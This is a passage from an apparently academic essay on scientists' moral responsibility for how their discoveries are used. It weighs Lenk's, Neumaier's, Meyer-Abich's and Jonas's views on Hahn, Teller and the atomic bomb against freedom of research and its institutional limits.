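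But he could offer technical skills as well as a signature. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, quotes Teller's 2001 memoirs, where he conceded that Szilard had been right and that the bomb's makers "bore a special responsibility". He still thought that they had known too little about politics to judge its use. He wrote that they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and given President Truman the results. Wellerstein adds that nobody on the project put any technical effort into this. The project's scientists are a good example of what Lenk means by a strategic position, since hardly anyone else could have done the work.

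### Hahn, and the line between discoverer and inventor

Otto Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant the uranium nucleus had split. In 1992 Lenk wrote that Hahn was probably not responsible for the atomic bomb, because he could not have had the decisive insights into the energy balance of the chain reaction. Hahn was a chemist, and such calculations were foreign to him. Lise Meitner, the physicist who had worked with him until the Nazis forced her to emigrate, saw the possibility of a bomb at once.

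Lenk (2011) connects the case with Weizsäcker's distinction between discoverers and inventors. In Weizsäcker's account, a discoverer usually cannot know the applications of something before finding it, and even afterwards practical use may be too far off to predict. An inventor works towards a use from the start. Hahn's splitting of the nucleus was a discovery and the building of the bomb was an invention, so the distinction would make Teller responsible but not Hahn.

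Lenk accepts this only as an idealisation, for two reasons. First, inventions too can have both useful and destructive applications, as the combustion engine, dynamite and nuclear energy do, so even an inventor with a clear purpose may not know what others will do with the product. Second, basic and applied research are merging, as he had already pointed out in 1992, so a scientist can be discovering and inventing at once.

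Scientists can also choose the more convenient label for their work. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb project, called it basic research, according to Lenk, though he also spoke of an experience of sin. Fieser told Lemann that he had "discovered" that a jelled fuel burns more efficiently than a free one. This is true, but he found it out while looking for a filling for a bomb. The contract and the purpose of the experiments are better guides to the kind of research than the scientist's own description.

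Hahn was a discoverer in Weizsäcker's sense, because he did not know what he would find. But the distinction excuses discoverers when the way to application is long, which fits Hahn less well because the way was short. Teller recalled that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Merle Tuve took the matter to the US Navy, which did not listen. In the summer of 1939, months after Hahn's publication, Szilard asked Teller to drive him to Albert Einstein. The visit led to the letter in which Einstein recommended an American bomb to President Roosevelt.

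### Neumaier's objections

Neumaier (2001) thinks that Lenk contrasts Fieser and Hahn too sharply, because he had not established how much Fieser knew about military uses and had underestimated how much Hahn knew about energy. Neumaier went back to Hahn and Strassmann's papers in the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften*. The title of their paper of 10 February 1939 includes "uranium fission", although Lenk had said that they mentioned the splitting of the nucleus only as a hypothesis at the end. They also cite Meitner and her nephew Otto Robert Frisch for experimental proof of "very energetic" fragments. In another paper of that year they describe themselves as nuclear chemists who stand fairly close to physics, which makes it harder to excuse Hahn on the grounds that he was a chemist.

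This shows that Hahn knew that splitting a nucleus releases a great deal of energy. It does not quite refute Lenk, who was writing about the chain reaction. A bomb also requires each splitting nucleus to set off others, but the passages Neumaier quotes are about the energy of the fragments.

Neumaier next argues that the idea of a bomb was already available. Lenk wrote in 1992 that Szilard formulated it in 1930, and Neumaier presumes that Szilard published it, so Hahn could have read it. But Lenk (2011) dates the idea to about 1933 and adds that Szilard patented it secretly in England. The later date is more plausible, since a chain reaction of this kind needs neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered only in 1932. If the patent was secret, Hahn could not have been expected to know of the idea. This part of the critique fails because Neumaier relied on Lenk's earlier account.

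Neumaier also responds to Klaus Hansen, who defended Hahn in 1985 by pointing out that Hahn worked with amounts of uranium too small to release noticeable energy. Hansen added that the time was ripe and somebody else would soon have made the discovery. Neumaier replies that if the time was ripe, the field must have been moving in that direction during the 1930s, and a competent scientist would have noticed. This reply is more convincing for fission than for the bomb. Neumaier believes Hahn's assurance that he had no inkling of atomic bombs when he made the discovery, but doubts that Hahn was unable to know.

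### Six conditions

To settle such cases, Neumaier lists conditions that must hold before anyone can ascribe responsibility to a person:

1. The person is of sound mind and can understand the action and its moral significance.
2. The person has a choice between at least two courses of action, and at least one of them can influence the situation. Cowardice is no excuse, though a threat to one's life may be.
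3. The person's action actually contributes to the outcome.
4. The outcome affects interests that a well-founded norm protects.
5. The person can recognise the situation, and the consequences are objectively foreseeable.
6. The person intends the outcome or knowingly accepts it.

The first four conditions are enough to make people liable for their own actions, meaning that they have a duty to make good the damage. The fifth adds guilt through negligence, and the sixth adds guilt through intent. When other people use a scientist's results, Neumaier requires the fifth condition even for liability, since otherwise scientists would be liable for any use of their work. The conditions are necessary but probably not sufficient, and the burden of proof lies with the accuser.

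Two common principles seem to rule out responsibility for how others use one's work. One is that a person has caused an event only if it would not have happened without them. Neumaier relaxes this, arguing that good reasons to assume a causal link are enough for co-responsibility. For example, nobody can prove that forests would recover if one driver stayed at home, but each driver's exhaust contributes to the damage. The other principle is that people are responsible only for their own actions. Neumaier restates it as responsibility for whatever they can influence, which sometimes includes what others do. Someone who sees a child being beaten and could safely step in is partly responsible for what follows.

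Neumaier judges that Hahn meets the fifth condition, because he could have foreseen that a bomb was likely. Hahn fails the second, because he had no means of influencing the American project and could not even criticise such work publicly in wartime Germany. Neumaier therefore acquits Hahn for lack of influence, whereas Lenk acquits him for lack of foresight.

However, Neumaier's reason for acquitting Hahn depends on the date. Before publication, Hahn could have delayed or withheld his results. Others might well have found fission soon afterwards, but Neumaier has given up the rule that a cause must be indispensable, so he cannot excuse Hahn on that ground. Hahn is protected at that point because he had much less reason to expect a bomb. Months later there was more reason to expect one, but the results were already published. The acquittal holds if responsibility requires foresight and influence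 at the same time, a condition Neumaier doesn't state.

### Meyer-Abich's opposite verdict

The philosopher Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich drew the opposite conclusion in 1988. He argued that the bomb was a direct result of basic research, so basic research is not exempt from responsibility, and anyone who contributed to the discovery of fission shares responsibility for the dead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He and Lenk both start from the observation that basic research passes into application without a clear break. Lenk therefore needs some further reason to excuse Hahn, but Meyer-Abich sees no such reason.

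Neumaier welcomes the clarity of Meyer-Abich's position but finds it implausible. Rejecting it does not free scientists from all responsibility, because they have other responsibilities even if they are not responsible for how their results are used. One theoretical insight can have many applications, anyone's work can be misused, and unforeseeable factors often enter later. Nikolaus August Otto, who built an early combustion engine, is not to blame for today's traffic jams. Neumaier objects that Meyer-Abich's principle would make practically everyone share responsibility for everything.

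The reply works against the general principle but less well against the particular case of the atomic bomb. The bomb followed the discovery of fission within seven years, a much shorter gap than the one between Otto's engine and the modern traffic jam, and physicists were warning governments within months of the discovery.

### Did, could or should have foreseen

Much of the disagreement about Hahn comes from treating three questions as one: whether he foresaw the bomb, whether he could have, and whether he should have. He probably did not foresee it, as even Neumaier believes. Lenk says he could not have and Neumaier says he could, but the answer changes between the experiment and the summer of 1939. Whether he should have foreseen it depends on how much effort one may demand of a chemist to find out, which documents from 1939 cannot settle.

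If only actual foresight counted, scientists could escape responsibility by not thinking about the matter. Neumaier mentions a German biochemist who took money from the army and, when asked whether he feared that his results would be used in biological weapons, said he did not care. If everything a person could possibly have foreseen counted, the result would be close to Meyer-Abich's position, especially in hindsight.

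Lenk's principle therefore needs the third test, and Neumaier supplies a version of it from Austrian criminal law. People are negligent if they fail to take the care one can expect of conscientious and sensible members of their profession or group. The harm must be sufficiently probable, not just theoretically possible. Neumaier argues that even the narrowest idea of scientific responsibility, the careful handling of data, includes a duty to look for available information about likely applications, so a researcher's internal duties lead to external ones.

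The test suits Fieser's case well. By 1941 a weapons chemist could learn from newspaper reports of burning cities what an incendiary bomb might do. The test is harder to apply to Hahn, because the legal standard for foreseeability is everyday experience, and nobody had everyday experience of splitting atoms. A standard based on what colleagues normally do is also weak if their habits are poor. If nuclear chemists in 1939 did not usually ask about applications, Hahn met the standard by not asking, and the professional code that Lenk wanted to go beyond would still determine whether Hahn had acted responsibly.

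What scientists should foresee also changes as they learn more. Contakes and Jashinsky do not blame Bruno Tesch for helping to develop the delousing agent Zyklon B, since nobody could then foresee that the Nazis would murder people with it. But Tesch later ran a firm that supplied the death camps, and he kept delivering after he learned about the gassings. A tribunal sentenced him to death after the war.

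## Freedom of research and its limits

Even a researcher who should have foreseen some harm can reply that they had a right to do the work. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects this right in Article 5(3), which begins, "Art and science, research and teaching are free." The philosopher Wilholt (2012), in *Die Freiheit der Forschung* ("The Freedom of Research"), names Austria, Greece and Portugal among the countries with similar clauses. France, Britain and the United States have no comparable legal protection, though people there appeal to the freedom of research just as readily.

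### A right against the state

In a 2011 footnote, Lenk describes Article 5(3) as mainly a defence against state interference. He gives no reasons, but there are historical ones. In 1837, seven Göttingen professors protested when their king set aside a liberal constitution. He dismissed them, and their university distanced itself from them. The psychologist Harald Mieg recalls the case in his essay in Mieg and colleagues, and the volume's preface mentions that the Portuguese dictatorship banned sociology.

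The Federal Constitutional Court read the article in much the same way in its 1973 judgment on universities. In the court's view, the state may not dictate researchers' questions or methods, or how they assess and publish their results. It may restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as life, health or human dignity. The court also called science an area of the individual scientist's own responsibility, so in its view scientists remain responsible for research that the state may not direct.

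This matters for Lenk's argument because a right against the state doesn't settle what researchers owe other people. Freedom of speech stops a government from punishing many kinds of lies, but it doesn't make it right to lie to a friend. Similarly, a physicist can have the right to pursue a project and still be wrong to pursue it.

A 1995 paper from Rhineland-Palatinate, *Zur ethischen Verantwortung* ("On Ethical Responsibility"), connects freedom and responsibility more closely by basing responsibility on freedom: the more freedom people have, and the more they can do with it, the more they have to answer for. The paper explicitly applies this to scientists and their freedom of research. Appealing to that freedom would then increase a researcher's responsibility, and a professor who chooses her own topics would be more responsible for them than an employee who works on assigned ones.

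### The case for exempting basic research

In 2011, Lenk quoted Mössbauer's reasons for saying that basic researchers have no responsibility. Mössbauer said that they are trying to understand how nature works. He conceded that applied physics is different, but he thought that Germans exaggerated the problem there too, and he mentioned reactor technology. He also said that nobody can simply ban science, and that if Germany stopped doing it, others would carry on elsewhere. Klaus von Klitzing, another German physicist with a Nobel Prize, also limited responsibility to the application of results. He gave the same reason, that one cannot ban research.

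Chain, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on penicillin, held society responsible for harmful applications of research. He thought scientists also had obligations to society, but as citizens.

The case for freedom of research is serious. Nobody can know a discovery in advance, and a democracy has parliaments and courts to decide how discoveries are applied. An unelected scientist who withholds a result because of its possible uses is making that decision for everyone.

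Still, the impossibility of a ban does not mean that nobody is responsible. Buckel, the Karlsruhe physicist, agreed with von Klitzing that, with a few exceptions, a ban was no solution. He argued that preventing every harmful discovery would mean stopping all research, and humanity would lose its chance of solving new problems. He therefore wanted scientists to speak openly about consequences. If the law cannot filter out dangerous results in advance, more depends on the people who first understand them.

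Mössbauer's point about other countries is a good argument against a German ban, because Germany would lose its research without preventing the discovery. It is weaker as an excuse for an individual, because Neumaier's co-responsibility does not require a contribution to be indispensable. A thief is still guilty even if someone else would have stolen the same thing. The comparison is unfair to most basic research, which is not wrong in itself, but work does not become permissible just because someone else would do it.

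Chain's claim that science is ethically neutral is partly right. Staubmann finds plausible the sociologist Max Weber's view that an empirical science can teach people what they can do, but never what they ought to do, because observation cannot test a moral judgement the way it tests a factual claim. However, this applies to the content of scientific theories. Doing research is an action, and people can judge it morally like any other action.

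Staubmann also describes how this neutrality arose. In seventeenth-century England the new science had political and religious ambitions, which became dangerous after the restoration of the monarchy in 1660. A royal charter protected the Royal Society from outside censorship and let it correspond freely with foreigners. In return, its members kept out of politics and religion. Robert Hooke's draft statutes committed them to "not meddling with Divinity, Metaphysics, Moralls", or with politics. This history suggests that scientists kept out of moral questions for political reasons as well as scientific ones, though it doesn't prove Chain wrong.

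In his essay in Mieg and colleagues, Lenk answers the two physicists with a letter Albert Einstein wrote in the 1930s. The physicist Max von Laue had argued that scientists should keep silent on political matters. Einstein replied that such restraint left leadership to blind and irresponsible people, as the situation in Germany showed. He asked where the world would be if Giordano Bruno or Voltaire had thought like that. The letter is a strong argument for speaking out, but it does not show that scientists are responsible for what others do with their results. Chain could accept this argument, since he also thought that scientists had duties as citizens.

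### Belsey on withholding a discovery

Belsey's 1978 rule, that scientists should not hand a discovery to a government likely to misuse it, is more directly relevant to Chain. Lenk reports that Belsey accepted the freedom of research in general but thought that dangerous fields carry special responsibilities. In Belsey's view, scientists who discover something that could be catastrophic for humanity cannot publicly disclaim responsibility for it.

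Lenk gives an older example of such a refusal. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a submarine but kept the idea to himself because he feared that people would use it to commit murder at the bottom of the sea. He worked as a military engineer and thought weapons necessary for defending freedom, but he objected to this treacherous way of killing. Belsey's rule would likewise allow a researcher to share some discoveries with a government and withhold others.

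Withholding results has drawbacks, though. Publication is one of a researcher's internal duties, and colleagues cannot check a result they never see. Secrecy also helps only as long as nobody else makes the discovery. Lenk notes in 2020 that Szilard came to trust in worldwide publication, hoping that the powers would hold one another in check if everyone had the knowledge. This is almost the opposite of Belsey's advice. Whether Szilard or Belsey is right in a given case depends on how many others are close to the same result and whether knowing about a danger makes it easier to defend against.

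Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law helps researchers who refuse to disclose their ideas. If the state may not dictate what researchers publish, it also cannot easily force a university scientist to hand over an unpublished idea. A scientist in an industrial laboratory is in a weaker position because the employer usually owns the result.

Belsey thought that ordinary morality was enough to justify all this. If so, Lenk's specific responsibility of researchers seems unnecessary, because scientists already share everyone's duty not to help a government commit mass murder.

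The two views fit together if "specific" refers to the situation and not to the moral rule. Everyone should help a drowning child, but only a lifeguard on duty has to watch the water. Lenk answered Belsey along these lines in 2011. He does not dispute that ordinary morality suffices, but adds that scientists and engineers, especially in applied research, sometimes occupy strategic positions where they have to consider the possible consequences of a decision even if they can foresee them only incompletely. Their special duty is then to look for dangers that others could not recognise. On this reading, Lenk's position is quite modest, since it gives scientists no separate moral code.

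### Research that is already an action

Hans Jonas attacked the exemption on different grounds. In a 1976 essay on freedom of inquiry and the public interest, he argued that the claim to unconditional freedom came from an older picture of science as contemplation. Freedom of thought can be unlimited because merely thinking about something, such as the stars, does not change it or harm anyone.

Modern science gains much of its knowledge by intervening in the world. Experiments on small amounts of lifeless matter behind closed doors hardly affect other people. But a medical trial acts on patients, and the first atomic bomb test was a real nuclear explosion. Actions that affect other people are subject to law and morality, even when their purpose is to gain knowledge. Research of this kind therefore has only the same conditional freedom as other actions.

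The argument doesn't depend on whether researchers can foresee how others will use their results. Mössbauer could say that basic researchers don't know this, but they do know what they are doing in the experiment. The court's 1973 reading of Article 5(3) is compatible with the argument because it allows limits that protect life and health.

This argument does not cover every case. Hahn's experiments were harmless as actions because they used so little uranium, and only the later use of the knowledge was dangerous. For such cases, Jonas also argued that theory and practice have merged within science itself. This is close to Lenk's point about genetics and has the same weakness, since it is truer of some fields than of others.

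Lenk took much from Jonas, but the catalogue entry for Lenk's 1991 anthology does not show whether the book includes a text by Jonas.

### Oaths, committees, politics and teaching

If researchers have duties beyond what the law requires, something has to make them likely to fulfil those duties. Lenk compares several instruments for this in his essay in Mieg and colleagues and is sceptical about most of them.

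Popper had proposed that scientists make a promise modelled on the Hippocratic oath. Lenk likes the idea but thinks it would have little effect, because hardly anyone could check whether scientists kept the promise, or enforce it. It might work for experiments on people and for field experiments, where researchers face the people they may harm. He wants other rules for the use of finished results.

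Lenk makes a similar distinction for ethics committees. They make sense in biomedical research, where a committee can examine a specific experiment before it begins and ask what will happen to the subjects. Some people want a permanent committee for all of science to assess the ethical, social and legal consequences of basic research and technical progress. He thinks such a committee would be hopelessly overtaxed, even with members from many disciplines, because it would have to assess the unknown future of an entire field without a specific plan to examine.

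He thinks these larger questions have to be dealt with politically, but he doesn't say which body should decide them or how. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his reading of Article 5(3), because if the right exists mainly to keep the state out of research, the state is an odd choice to supervise it. One solution would be for the state to regulate dangerous procedures and applications while leaving researchers free to choose their questions. That would suit nuclear power better than genetics, where research and application are hard to separate.

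Political decisions also depend on what advice politicians receive and whether they listen to it. In 1945 the Franck Report, by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area before invited Japanese observers. The American government did not follow this advice. The German physicists who protested against nuclear weapons in 1957 addressed the public, and according to Mieg their declaration had a lasting influence on the debate. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that scientists who want to influence politics may need to do so publicly.

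According to Lenk, apparently the only realistic solution is to use teaching to strengthen researchers' sense of co-responsibility and to discuss it through cases. He wants scientists to notice moral conflicts and not suppress them for the sake of their careers, as fierce competition tempts them to do. His examples are a German cancer research scandal, a young German physicist and a Korean stem cell researcher who both manipulated data, and the genetic modification of embryos in China. Most of these are cases of fraud, which violates internal responsibility. They show that competition can corrupt people, but only the Chinese case has much to do with external responsibility.

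His objection to the oath also applies to teaching, since nobody can check whether a seminar on Haber changes what a chemist does twenty years later. Unlike an oath, teaching can train people to recognise problems they would otherwise overlook. But rules or sanctions are needed for researchers who recognise a problem and go ahead anyway.

Lenk accepts these imperfect instruments because he also insists that nobody should needlessly hinder science. Apart from the value of knowledge, Staubmann gives a practical reason for this. People need research to repair the damage earlier technology has done and to avoid more of it. Restricting science in general would slow the search for both remedies and new dangers. Yet leaving science alone would mean ignoring the harm that researchers are sometimes the first to see. Lenk admits that he has no ready-made solution to this conflict.

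### Later positions

Wilholt asks a question that Lenk mostly passes over, namely why research should have special freedom at all. Some people regard this freedom as obviously necessary, while others see it as a trick by which scientists escape responsibility, and he thinks that neither side examines the reasons for it. He distinguishes three:

- Autonomy: people need knowledge to pursue any goal, so the freedom to acquire it is part of being able to direct one's own life.
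- Knowledge: science as a joint enterprise produces better results if researchers can follow different approaches.
- Democracy: citizens rely on scientific information to form political opinions, so those in power must not be able to manipulate it.

His example for the last reason is George W. Bush's administration, which tried to influence government research on climate change. He concludes that knowledge has no value in itself, but that freedom of research serves important goods and nobody should give it up lightly.

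Justified in this way, freedom of research extends only as far as the reasons for it. The democratic argument protects a climate scientist from a minister who dislikes her results, but it does little for a secret weapons project, which gives voters no information. Fieser could hardly have claimed protection for his napalm contract on that ground. Wilholt's approach therefore leaves room for Lenk's external responsibility, and it explains better than Lenk does what a society loses when it interferes too readily with research.

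The philosopher Tim Henning's 2024 book *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Moral* ("Academic Freedom and Morality") argues that moral considerations affect how much evidence a claim needs. If a false claim would do serious harm, for instance to a group of people, researchers need stronger evidence before they assert it. Moral criticism can then be a demand for better science and need not be an attack on academic freedom. This blurs the line between internal and external responsibility, since how careful researchers must be depends partly on who would suffer from a mistake. But the argument concerns harm done by errors, so it does not cover cases like the atomic bomb, where the research results were correct.

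Mieg places responsibility more on the profession than on individual researchers. In his essay in the collection by Mieg and colleagues, he argues that science has become a normal, though privileged, occupation. The number of full-time professorships in West Germany rose from about 5,500 in 1950 to about 34,000 in 1995. He writes that nobody has to be a hero to do science today, since qualifications are enough. In return for the right to govern itself, the profession has to set standards and turn many ethical questions into guidelines. Mieg admits that this works better in universities than in industrial laboratories.

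The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of research, is his example of this self-organisation. Its predecessor was founded in 1920 at the suggestion of Fritz Haber. In 2014 the DFG and the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, published joint recommendations on security-relevant research, meaning work that others could misuse to cause serious harm. The two organisations ask researchers to weigh the risks, reduce them where possible and, in extreme cases, give up a project even if it is legal. They also ask research institutions to set up ethics committees to advise on such projects. They updated the recommendations in 2022.

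These committees have a narrower task than the committee Lenk thought would be overtaxed, because they examine particular projects with a recognisable risk. The recommendation to abandon a legal project if necessary also resembles Belsey's view that scientists may have to withhold a discovery. Neither similarity shows that Lenk influenced the recommendations. The recommendations rely mainly on researchers to report their own work, so a scientist who sees no danger in a project may never bring it to a committee.
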